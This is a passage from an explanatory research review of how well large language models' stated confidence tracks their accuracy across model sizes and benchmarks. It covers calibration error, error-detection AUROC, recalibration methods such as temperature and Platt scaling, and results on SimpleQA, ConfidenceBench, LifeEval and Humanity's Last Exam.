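| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.2% | 0.119 | 0.755 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.7% | 0.131 | 0.727 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.1% | 0.176 | 0.748 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78.5% | 0.177 | 0.721 |

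The highest ECE is more than twice the lowest. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning got 91.5% right and had a low ECE of 0.075, but its AUROC was only 0.578, slightly below that of Qwen3-1.7B.

### SimpleQA and the problem of unpublished sizes

Multiple-choice questions let a model guess from a list, so the trend should also be checked on questions without one. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions, in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. One question, for example, asks who received a particular engineering award in 2010. They asked models for a best guess and a percentage confidence, sorted the answers into 15 intervals by stated confidence, and plotted the accuracy in each.

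GPT-4o was better calibrated than GPT-4o mini, and o1-preview was better calibrated than o1-mini, but all four consistently overstated their confidence. Wei and colleagues also asked each question 100 times and used the frequency of the most common answer as a measure of confidence. The larger models were again better calibrated. For o1-preview, this frequency roughly matched the accuracy, so it was a better guide to accuracy than the percentage the model stated.

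The way the questions were chosen probably makes the models look more overconfident than they would on ordinary questions. The question writers kept a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, was wrong. This selects for questions that such models get wrong, including ones they get wrong confidently. The selection should matter less when comparing large and small models.

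A bigger problem for that comparison is the difference in accuracy. On the standard version of the test, which doesn't ask for confidence, GPT-4o got 38.2% right and GPT-4o mini 8.6%, while o1-preview got 42.7% and o1-mini 8.1%. As with models A and B earlier, an overconfident large model would look about 30 points better calibrated than the smaller one even if both stated the same confidence. SimpleQA is good evidence that the larger models' confidence is closer to the truth, but it doesn't show that they are better at recognising their own errors.

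*Chinese SimpleQA* (2024) repeated the test with questions in Chinese and included open models. The two OpenAI pairs ranked in the same order. Within Qwen2.5, the 72B model was the best calibrated, followed by 32B, 7B and 3B. All the models were overconfident when they stated confidence above 50%.

We can learn more about the effect of size from the Qwen2.5 result than from the OpenAI results, because Alibaba publishes its models' parameter counts. We don't know the sizes of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, so we can't work out how much improvement to expect from a given increase in size, or whether GPT-4o mini is unusually good for its size when its AUROC beats that of Llama 3.1 405B. OpenAI may also have trained the two models differently, which outsiders can't check. Results from closed models can therefore support the claim that a company's larger model has better or worse confidence than its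 smaller one, but they can't show that the number of parameters is the cause.

Even a published size can be ambiguous. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3B of its 30B parameters for each token. In the study by Tao and colleagues, it had a higher AUROC than Qwen3-32B, which uses all its parameters for every token (0.733 against 0.689), but a slightly worse ECE (0.264 against 0.228). These results are very good for a 3B model but ordinary for a 30B model, and it isn't obvious which comparison is fairer.

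### What research from 2026 adds

Newer studies mostly confirm that calibration improves with size. Shen found that expected calibration error (ECE) fell with size in every model family tested, as accuracy rose towards confidence, which stayed nearly constant. In ffrench-Constant and colleagues' results, the larger model had the lower Brier score in every comparison between models of the same generation, although that score also improves with accuracy.

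*When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) tested models that grade answers automatically. Averaged over three datasets, the ECE of stated confidence was 0.197 for a group of small models and 0.142 for a group of large ones. The small group included Llama 8B, GPT-oss-20B and a 4B Qwen model, and the large group included Llama 70B, GPT-oss-120B and 80B Qwen models, so the model families are fairly well matched. Accuracy improved with size on all three datasets, but the effect on calibration was less consistent and depended on how the study measured confidence.

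In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from five families. They standardised scores within each family so that a family that is good overall wouldn't distort the effect of size. ECE and AUROC mostly improved with size, but this trend was also weaker than in earlier work. The results combine several measures of confidence, including stated confidence, so the trend for stated confidence alone may not be weaker.

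The clearest contrary evidence comes from *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), which tested models on questions about medical images and reports that scaling "did not mitigate the overconfidence or miscalibration". This is a reason to doubt that larger models are always better calibrated. However, when comparing model sizes, the paper measured confidence by sampling several answers to the same question, so it didn't directly test the confidence that models state.

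Results on error detection conflict more, sometimes for the very same models. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) tested three Qwen3 models on mathematics before training them further:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | AUROC on MMLU-Pro (Tao and colleagues) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26.8% | 0.531 | 0.691 | 0.584 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.5% | 0.468 | 0.641 | 0.691 |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.0% | 0.474 | 0.640 | 0.712 |

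On mathematics, the smallest model detected errors best, and going from 4B to 8B changed almost nothing. On MMLU-Pro, AUROC rose with each increase in model size. The mathematics results come from a single run, so they deserve less weight, but they show that the pattern on MMLU-Pro may not hold for other subjects.

Results for Gemma 3 also conflict. Tao and colleagues found that its AUROC rose from 0.513 at 1B to 0.718 at 27B, but in Cacioli's atlas none of the four sizes scored above 0.565. Tao and colleagues used MMLU-Pro and asked for a short analysis before the answer, whereas Cacioli used MMLU, which is easier, and asked for the answer straight away. Either difference could explain the gap, and neither study tested them separately. Perhaps confidence distinguishes right from wrong answers better in larger Gemma models only when the model writes out some reasoning first.

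The atlas also includes several closed families:

| Family | Smaller to larger | AUROC on MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | nano, mini, full | 0.582, 0.651, 0.649 |
| Claude 4.5 | Haiku, Sonnet, Opus | 0.767, 0.795, 0.798 |
| Gemini 2.5 | Flash, Pro | 0.728, 0.712 |
| Gemini 3.1 | Flash-Lite, Pro | 0.655, 0.765 |

In the two families with three models, nearly all of the gain comes between the smallest and the middle-sized model. This resembles the levelling off in Qwen3, but the differences between the best models are too small to mean much. Claude Opus 4.5 got only 79 of the 1,500 questions wrong, so a few different errors could change their order.

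A smaller test is more likely to produce too few errors to measure how well a model detects them. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) tested each model on 108 questions. AUROC was 0.919 for GPT-5 and 0.644 for GPT-5 nano, which fits the idea that size helps, but GPT-4.1 nano (0.873) did better than GPT-4.1 mini (0.786). Another model answered all 108 questions correctly, so its AUROC could not be calculated. To find out whether the largest models are better at detecting their errors, researchers need questions that these models still often get wrong.

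## Do larger models become more cautious, or only more accurate?

An overconfident model's ECE can fall because the model states lower confidence or because it answers more questions correctly at the same confidence. In the model families with published sizes, most of the improvement comes from higher accuracy. Average stated confidence stays near 90%, and accuracy rises towards it.

A model might also become cautious selectively, stating lower confidence on answers that turn out to be wrong while keeping the same average confidence. ECE can miss this change, but AUROC measures it, and in some model families AUROC improves with size.

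### Splitting ECE into confidence and accuracy

ECE averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers, ignoring their signs. If confidence exceeds accuracy in every group, all the gaps have the same sign, and the average simplifies:

ECE = Σ (nₖ / n) × (confidenceₖ − accuracyₖ) = average confidence − accuracy

A one-point drop in average confidence and a one-point rise in accuracy then have exactly the same effect on ECE. If some groups are underconfident, their gaps add to ECE instead of cancelling, so ECE is larger than this difference. In both cases,

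average confidence ≤ accuracy + ECE

Many papers publish accuracy and ECE but not average confidence. Adding accuracy and ECE gives an upper bound on average confidence, and this bound is close to the true average when nearly every group is overconfident.

Model size can affect calibration by changing confidence as well as accuracy. In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that among the image classifiers they studied, larger networks were more accurate but had a higher ECE, because their confidence had risen even more. They suggest that once a network classifies almost all its training images correctly, training can still lower its loss by making it more confident. That confidence was a probability computed by the network, so the result doesn't carry over directly to confidence that a language model states in words or numbers.

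### Eleven models from 0.5B to 14B

The most direct evidence on small language models comes from Shen, who tested five Qwen2.5 models, three Llama 3 models and three Gemma 3 models on TruthfulQA and ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions. Shen set aside 200 questions from each test for fitting corrections and used the remaining 1,271 ARC questions and 617 TruthfulQA questions for the results. The eleven models made 25,168 predictions in all.

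Before running the models, Shen found that the correct option came first in all 817 TruthfulQA questions, so a model that always answered "A" would have scored 100%. After Shen shuffled the options, always answering "A" scored 24.8%. Without the shuffling, any model that tended to choose the first option would have looked more accurate, and therefore better calibrated, even if its stated confidence stayed the same.

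Median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both tests. The Qwen2.5 results on TruthfulQA show how this affects ECE. The last column gives the ECE of a hypothetical model with the same accuracy that always states 90% confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Ceiling on average confidence | ECE if it always stated 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 22.4% | 0.631 | 86% | 0.676 |
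| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 42.9% | 0.412 | 84% | 0.471 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.0% | 0.389 | 98% | 0.310 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.2% | 0.211 | 90% | 0.208 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 78.5% | 0.129 | 91% | 0.115 |

From the smallest model to the largest, accuracy rises by 56 points and ECE falls by 50 points. The ceiling on average confidence does not trend downward. The hypothetical model, whose confidence never changes, does about as well as the real ones. Shen's explanation is that "accuracy climbs toward a fixed confidence level" and that larger models do not hedge more.

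The other two families fit this explanation. For Gemma 3 on TruthfulQA, the ceiling is 91% at 1B, 95% at 4B and 93% at 12B. For Llama it rises from about 79% at 1B to 84% at 3B and 91% at 8B, so the larger Llama models may even be bolder. (The 1B figure is rough, because more than a quarter of that model's replies had no usable confidence, and some of those count towards its accuracy but not its ECE.)

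Confidence can also rise so much that a more accurate model is no better calibrated. On ARC, Qwen2.5-3B got 75.0% right and the 1.5B model 66.5%, but the 3B model's expected calibration error (ECE) was slightly worse (0.229 against 0.210). Average confidence can exceed accuracy by no more than the ECE, so it was at most 88% for the 1.5B model and 98% for the 3B model.

The models Shen tested went up to 14B and answered without writing out any reasoning. The Qwen3 results from Tao and colleagues, given earlier, go up to 32B and used a prompt that asked for a short analysis first. Adding accuracy and ECE gives an upper limit on average confidence of between 90% and 93% at all six sizes, from 0.6B to 32B. Over that range, accuracy rises by 45 points and ECE falls by 44. Here too, the larger models are better calibrated almost entirely because their answers are more accurate.

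If a larger model's ECE is low because its accuracy is high, its ECE will rise on harder questions unless its stated confidence falls too.

### Why error detection can stay near chance

On ARC, Gemma 3 1B answered 25.5% of questions correctly, with an ECE of 0.687. Gemma 3 12B answered 89.2% correctly, with an ECE of 0.068. But the larger model's confidence was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.509 compared with 0.516 for the 1B model.

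AUROC compares a model's stated confidence on its right answers with that on its wrong answers. If the two sets look alike, AUROC is 0.5 whether the model gets 10% or 90% of the questions right. Gemma 3 12B made about 137 errors on ARC, and on the whole it stated the same confidence on them as on its 1,134 correct answers. GPT-4 is the extreme case, since it stated 100% confidence on every GSM8K answer.

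The Brier score can also improve without any better separation. Yang and colleagues use a standard way of splitting it into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

Calibration error here is the average squared gap between a stated confidence and the actual accuracy at that confidence. Resolution measures how much accuracy varies between stated confidences, so it is zero for a model that always states the same value. Model B from the first section stated 90% on everything and was right 88% of the time. Its Brier score is 0.0004 − 0 + 0.1056 = 0.106, almost all of it from the last term. That term shrinks from 0.25 at 50% accuracy to 0.09 at 90%, so a larger model that is more accurate can get a much better Brier score even with a resolution of zero. Yang and colleagues found that resolution was generally low in the models they tested, because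 most gave confidences within a narrow range.

Larger models may have better information about their errors without stating it. In *Bigger or Cheaper?*, Ferdous (2026) tested two models that answer questions about images, Qwen2-VL 2B and 7B. Each question asked which of four foods a photograph showed. The test used 100 photographs, each in its original form and in 18 degraded versions, such as blurred or darkened ones. Ferdous ran both models in a compressed 4-bit form, which stores each parameter less precisely to save memory, and also ran the 2B model uncompressed.

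| Model | Accuracy | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of token probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2B, uncompressed | 90.4% | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| 2B, 4-bit | 88.8% | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| 7B, 4-bit | 93.5% | 0.69 | 0.98 |

Ferdous compares the two compressed models and concludes that the gap between token probability and stated confidence widens with size, from 0.19 to 0.29. But the uncompressed 2B model has a gap of 0.39, which casts doubt on this conclusion. Compression seems to have damaged the 2B model's token probabilities, making its gap look smaller. A safer conclusion is that the 7B model's stated confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones much less well than its token probability did. On average, the models made only about 7 to 11 errors on each version of the 100 photographs, so many of the AUROCs behind these averages are noisy. The exception was the darkest version,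 where accuracy fell to about 60% for the 2B model and 80% for the 7B model.

The uncompressed 2B model's stated confidence was well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.011, but it hardly separated right answers from wrong ones. The model's token probability had a worse ECE, 0.053, but separated them almost perfectly.

### Recalibration leaves AUROC unchanged

As described earlier, Tian and colleagues recalibrated ChatGPT's confidences by fitting a rule that turns each stated confidence into a corrected one.

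The usual rules can reduce ECE a great deal but can't improve AUROC. To see why, call the rule g, and suppose that it is strictly increasing, so that a higher confidence always stays higher after correction. Now take any right answer with confidence a and any wrong answer with confidence b:

- If a > b, then g(a) > g(b).
- If a < b, then g(a) < g(b).
- If a = b, then g(a) = g(b).

Every pair therefore counts towards AUROC as it did before, so AUROC doesn't change. *proxymate* (2026), a paper on correcting imperfect measurements, gives essentially this proof. Shen proves the related result that the answers with a corrected confidence of at least g(t) are exactly those with an original confidence of at least t. Recalibration therefore offers no new trade-off between the number of questions a model answers and the share it gets wrong.

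Rules that merge confidence values are an exception. Isotonic regression, for example, fits a series of steps that never go down. If a model is right less often when it states 95% than when it states 90%, isotonic regression gives both groups of answers the same corrected value. This turns pairs in the wrong order into ties and can raise AUROC on the questions used for fitting. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) proves that the method fills in the dents in the ROC curve, whose area is AUROC, but can't improve the curve beyond that. Merging also leaves fewer thresholds to choose from. In Shen's study, isotonic regression reduced the number of distinct confidence values from 20.2 to 5.3 on average, and in the worst cases to one.

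### The limit of temperature scaling

The best-known recalibration rule is temperature scaling. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, trace it to a test of probability forecasts that the statistician David Cox published in 1958. Guo and colleagues made it popular for neural networks. It is easiest to follow in terms of odds, which are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. A confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. Temperature scaling uses a single number T, the temperature:

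new odds = (old odds)^(1/T)

At temperature T = 2, odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1, so a probability of 90% becomes 75%. At very high temperatures, any odds approach 1 to 1, which is 50%.

For many small models this isn't enough. A confidence above 50% has odds above 1, and any positive power of a number above 1 is also above 1. The corrected confidence therefore stays above 50% at every temperature. If a model states more than 50% on every question but gets fewer than half of them right, then after any temperature scaling

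ECE ≥ average confidence − accuracy > 0.5 − accuracy

A model that is right 25% of the time can't get below an ECE of 0.25 this way.

Platt scaling, an older method with two adjustable numbers, avoids the limit. In terms of odds, it is

new odds = m × (old odds)^a

The multiplier m can be less than 1, so it can push a confidence below 50%. If a model always states 90% but is right only 25% of the time, its odds should be 1 to 3, or ⅓. With a = 1 and m = 1/27, its stated odds of 9 become 9/27 = ⅓. As long as a is positive, which it was in all 22 of Shen's combinations of model and test, the rule is strictly increasing, so AUROC doesn't change.

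Shen's results show the difference:

| Model and test | Accuracy | ECE as stated | ECE after temperature scaling | Limit (0.5 − accuracy) | ECE after Platt scaling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, TruthfulQA | 22.4% | 0.631 | 0.283 | 0.276 | 0.060 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, TruthfulQA | 24.8% | 0.539 | 0.254 | 0.252 | 0.073 |
| Gemma 3 1B, ARC | 25.5% | 0.687 | 0.262 | 0.245 | 0.030 |
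| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.033 | none | 0.033 |

In eight of the 22 combinations, the best temperature was the highest one Shen allowed, 100. According to the results table, five of these eight ended within one percentage point of the limit and the largest gap was three points, although Shen writes that all eight were within one point. Platt scaling made Qwen2.5-14B slightly worse on ARC, and temperature scaling had the lower ECE in six combinations, although Shen describes Platt scaling as an improvement and better than temperature scaling in every case. Platt scaling's clear advantage is with models that get fewer than half the questions right.

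For multiple-choice questions, another way to avoid the limit is to ask the model for a probability for every possible answer, as Wang, Szarvas and colleagues (2024) did in *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models*. Temperature scaling then pulls the probabilities towards an even split among the options. With four options, the chosen answer's confidence can fall to 25% instead of stopping at 50%. This works only if the model gives every option some probability, since temperature scaling leaves a stated 0% at 0%.

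A correction for one model or test may not suit another. Qwen2.5-7B needed a temperature of 0.97 on ARC, which is almost no correction, but 8.94 on TruthfulQA. Leaving out the eight combinations of model and test that hit the maximum temperature, Shen found an average ECE of 0.157 with one temperature for everything, 0.155 with one for each test, and 0.072 with one for each combination. Users therefore need questions with known answers from their own task, even if they know the model's size.

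### What the small models could safely answer

A low ECE doesn't show that a model can work unsupervised, so Shen ran the stricter test mentioned earlier, looking for a confidence threshold that keeps the error rate under 20% with 95% certainty.

The procedure tries each distinct confidence value from the 200 questions set aside earlier as a threshold. For each threshold, it counts the answers the model would keep and the errors among them. A standard statistical method, the Clopper–Pearson bound, then gives the highest error rate still plausible given those counts. The procedure makes the bound stricter as the number of thresholds grows, because one of many could look safe by luck. If several thresholds pass, the procedure uses the lowest, which lets the model answer the most questions. If none passes, a person handles every question.

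These are the results for the three combinations that passed:

| Model and test | Questions answered without review | Errors among them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% |

TruthfulQA was the only benchmark where stated confidence filtered out many questions. The threshold there was 0.702 after Platt scaling. Scaling lowered a stated confidence of 100% to 0.94, so the model could give that answer unsupervised. On a legal question about domestic violence, the model gave a wrong answer with a stated confidence of 90%, which scaling lowered to 0.696, just below the threshold.

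No combination passed when Shen lowered the permitted error rate to 10%, partly because there were so few test questions. For a model that uses 20 distinct confidence values and keeps all 200 answers, the bound allows at most 8 errors, or 4%. Even Qwen2.5-14B got about 8% of ARC questions wrong. With more questions, the bound would be closer to a model's real error rate, so some of these failures may be due more to the small sample than to the model.

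The guarantee also applies only to questions like those used to choose the threshold. Shen applied thresholds chosen on ARC to TruthfulQA with five models, and all five exceeded the 20% error limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 points. Fitting a new temperature on TruthfulQA reduced Gemma 3 12B's excess from 12.6 points to 0.9, but the model then answered only 35% of the questions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the excess stayed near 30 points. Its AUROC on TruthfulQA was 0.519, meaning its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, so a threshold could do little to reduce errors.

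### Evidence that some larger models are more cautious

Shen's AUROC results don't fit the idea that size improves only accuracy. In Qwen2.5, error detection improves on both tests:

| Family | Sizes | AUROC on ARC | AUROC on TruthfulQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B | 0.522, 0.492, 0.554, 0.579, 0.655 | 0.477, 0.495, 0.537, 0.581, 0.629 |
| Llama 3 | 1B, 3B, 8B | 0.531, 0.533, 0.538 | 0.503, 0.468, 0.519 |
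| Gemma 3 | 1B, 4B, 12B | 0.516, 0.544, 0.509 | 0.489, 0.527, 0.640 |

An AUROC of 0.655 is still weak, but higher accuracy alone wouldn't produce it. Unlike the 0.5B model, Qwen2.5-14B tends to state lower confidence on its wrong answers. Llama shows almost no such change up to 8B, and Gemma shows it only on TruthfulQA. Tao and colleagues found a larger rise in AUROC in Qwen3, from 0.526 at 0.6B to 0.712 at 8B, which is further evidence of selective caution.

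*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) measures the same thing by fitting a line that predicts accuracy from stated confidence. The line was steeper for more advanced models such as GPT-4o and o1, so a given difference in their stated confidence corresponded to a larger difference in accuracy. They were still overconfident when they stated 100% confidence, since some of those answers were wrong. However, these models differ from weaker ones in much more than size.

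*BAS* (2026) reports that larger models tend to have higher accuracy and more reliable confidence, with several exceptions. Its measures of reliability include ECE and the average error rate as a model answers more questions, starting with the ones it is most confident about. Both improve when accuracy improves, so we can't tell from them whether the larger models were more cautious.

There is also some evidence that larger models are less confident overall. Yang and colleagues found that average confidence drops beyond a certain size in some families, though they too attribute most of the improvement in calibration to accuracy. In Tao and colleagues' study, six models all got 77–79% of questions right, so accuracy can't explain their differences in ECE. The upper limits on their average confidence range from 86% for Grok 3 to 97% for GPT-4.1. Average confidence therefore differs between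 models, but the comparison doesn't show that size lowers it, because most of these developers don't publish model sizes.

A cleaner test would prevent accuracy from rising much, so that ECE could improve only through changes in confidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this with a question set called LifeEval. Each question gives a model a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official US life tables give the actual probability. Because nobody can know when a particular person will die, the best possible guesses would succeed only 56.8% of the time on average. Ten of the eleven models scored between 53% and 55%.

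The one pair from the same family with published sizes was Llama 3.1:

| Model | Actual chance of success | Average stated confidence | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.4% | 59.9% | 0.142 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.5% | 72.0% | 0.185 |

The larger model's guesses were slightly more accurate, but its confidence rose by more than twice as much as its accuracy, so its calibration got worse. This is only one pair of models on an unusual task, but we would expect this result if larger models are better calibrated on other tasks mainly because they are more accurate. The five models that Michael and colleagues class as reasoning models were much better calibrated. They stated 53.5% confidence on average and had a 54.2% chance of success, with an average ECE of 0.037. Models can therefore state low confidence when a task calls for it, but the increase from 8B to 70B parameters didn't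 lead to this.

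## Are the strongest current models still overconfident?

Even the strongest models are still heavily overconfident on questions they usually get wrong. On questions they nearly always get right, many now state less confidence than their accuracy justifies. The same model can therefore look overconfident in one study and too cautious in another.

### ConfidenceBench

Some of the best results for recent models come from ConfidenceBench, a multiple-choice test that ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote to measure stated confidence. They keep its 200 questions private so that developers can't train models on them. There are 50 questions of each of four kinds:

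- Spatial reasoning, such as working out where a marble ends up if someone drops it into a mug with a hole in the bottom and then turns the mug over.
- Mathematics in which a single rounding error leads to a plausible wrong answer.
- Word lookup, such as recalling the fifth word of a particular chapter in a Harry Potter book.
- Unknowable facts, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026.

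Fifteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered all the questions in three runs. A human volunteer answered them once, with internet access and one minute per question. The table shows some of the results, along with the expected scores of someone who guesses at random and always states 25%.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
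| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.096 |
| Random guessing at 25% | 25% | 0.1875 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.198 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

The two best models scored about the same as the human tester, but one person with a minute per question is a weak benchmark for human calibration. Five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing, even though they got 55% to 69% of the questions right. Flash-Lite would have scored 0.247 if it had stated 55% every time.

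The larger model in each generation had the lower Brier score, but the gap was 0.264 between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite and only 0.002 between GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano. At its lowest reasoning setting, however, the full GPT-5 scored 0.141, worse than both Mini and Nano. The comparison with Nano is a little uncertain because Nano gave no usable answer to 18.7% of the questions, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues scored each of these as a random guess at 25%. Most such refusals were on word-lookup questions, where models declined to reproduce copyrighted text.

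Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question. Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial reasoning and word lookup but slightly underconfident on the unknowable questions. Models tended to state 25% confidence on the unknowable questions but picked the right option more than 25% of the time.

The unknowable questions, such as what colour a kiosk was on a certain day, are a fairly easy test of self-knowledge because a model can recognise them from their wording. Questions that look answerable but that the model will get wrong are harder to recognise.

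### Overconfident on hard questions, underconfident on easy ones

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern they call the hard–easy effect. Michael and colleagues ran a preregistered study to look for this effect in 11 language models. Across LifeEval and five existing question sets, the models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time.

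That nine-point gap is an average of errors in both directions. This table gives stated confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points, for six of the models on four of the sets:

| Question set | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logic puzzles from a law-school admission test | +55 | +51 | +50 | +26 | +1 | −15 |
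| True-or-false trivia | +17 | +12 | +8 | +8 | +14 | −3 |
| Science trivia | +3 | −1 | −5 | −5 | −2 | −15 |
| Reading comprehension from the SAT | +2 | −6 | −14 | −16 | −6 | −22 |

All six models got at least 83% of the reading questions right, and only the smallest was overconfident on them. On the logic puzzles, the four models on the left got between 34% and 45% right and were very overconfident. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 got 96.5% of the same puzzles right, so for them the puzzles were easy. The overall gap of nine points would have been different with more logic puzzles and less trivia. (Only 86 logic puzzles remained after Michael and colleagues removed those that any of the models had failed to answer in a usable form.)

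In the fifth set, HaluEval, the models judged answers supplied to them, so a model couldn't reduce its overconfidence by answering more questions correctly. The prompt presented each answer as the model's own, and 52.1% of the answers were correct. Claude Sonnet 4 stated 95.7% confidence on average, and o3 stated 53.8%. Llama 3.1 70B stated 63.7% and the 8B version 71.2%, so the larger model was less overconfident here. On LifeEval, as described above, the larger Llama was more overconfident.

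LifeEval can vary the difficulty while keeping the task the same. Guessing someone's age at death to within one year is much harder than guessing it to within 20.

| Permitted error | Actual chance of success | Average stated confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 9.6% | 34.2% |
| 20 years | 92.0% | 80.5% |

From the hardest version to the easiest, the chance of success rises by 82 points, but stated confidence rises by only 46. Confidence is too high on the hardest version and too low on the easiest.

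To compare models, Michael and colleagues fitted a line that predicts overconfidence from difficulty, where difficulty is one minus the best achievable chance of success. If a model made the best possible guesses but never changed its confidence, each extra point of difficulty would add a point of overconfidence, so the slope would be 1. If its confidence tracked difficulty perfectly, the slope would be 0. The results cover almost the whole range:

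| Model | Slope |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 0.996 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.941 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.874 |
| GPT-4o | 0.604 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.327 |
| o3 | 0.189 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.180 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.092 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.053 |

Claude Haiku 3 stated about 80% on average and hardly adjusted to the difficulty. Michael and colleagues class all five models with the lowest slopes in the table as reasoning models. Some of these models may have had an unfair advantage, because the US life tables behind LifeEval are public. Using another model as a judge, Michael and colleagues found clear signs of specific values from the life tables in about 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in half of o3's. But they found them in only one of Claude Sonnet 3.7's 751 responses, and its slope is still low. The hard–easy effect also remained when they kept only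 the responses with no sign of the life tables.

Michael and colleagues explain the effect, in both people and models, by treating confidence as a noisy signal of accuracy. Because the signal is noisy, confidence changes less than accuracy does when difficulty changes. This is enough to produce overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones, without any motive such as vanity.

Models, or at least older ones, may be worse than people at adjusting their confidence to the difficulty of a question. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o on physics, chemistry and biology questions at high-school, college and expert level. They found that the models' confidence was less sensitive to difficulty than that of people in a 2008 psychology study. The comparison is rough because they didn't have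 the 2008 questions and used different ones.

In their results, GPT-4o's confidence changed little between high-school and expert questions. When it was simply asked for an answer and a confidence, its average accuracy across the three subjects fell from 82% on high-school questions to 49% on expert ones, and its ECE rose from 0.12 to 0.37. In a smaller test, with 100 open-ended questions from each of two sets, GPT-4o was more confident on the set where it was less accurate. It was right 74% of the time on NaturalQuestions and stated 77% confidence, while on SimpleQA it was right 31% of the time and stated 87%.

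### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions that the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released in January 2025. Its results are the longest public record of stated confidence on questions at the limit of what models can do. According to the paper that introduced it, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the prompt asks for an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%, as in SimpleQA. The measure is a relative of ECE called root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which squares the gaps before averaging them:

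RMS calibration error = √( Σ (nₖ / n) × (accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ)² )

Large gaps count for more than they do in ECE, so the RMS error is never smaller than ECE on the same groups, and accuracy plus RMS error is still an upper limit on average confidence. The leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page reports the error on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column of this table adds the limit:

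| Model | Accuracy | RMS calibration error | Upper limit on average confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 | 92% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83 | 89% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 91% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.4% | 51 | 97% |

When the exam came out, models typically had errors above 80 and accuracy below 10%. In April 2025, Han, Lee and colleagues reported in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* that those two models had much lower errors than their predecessors. By December 2026, the eleven models on the leaderboard with both an accuracy above 30% and a published error had errors between 20 and 57.

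Gemini 3.1 Pro's improvement over GPT-4o could come entirely from higher accuracy, since the limit on its average confidence is no lower than GPT-4o's. The limits for the GPT-5 and Claude models are about 10 points lower than GPT-4o's, which suggests that their stated confidence may also be somewhat lower. But even an average confidence of 80% would be far too high for a model that gets about a third of the questions right.

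Two features of the exam make models look worse than they would on an ordinary test of the same difficulty. As with SimpleQA, the organisers selected questions that leading models had got wrong. Some of the official answers were also wrong, so a model that was confident and correct could still count as overconfident.

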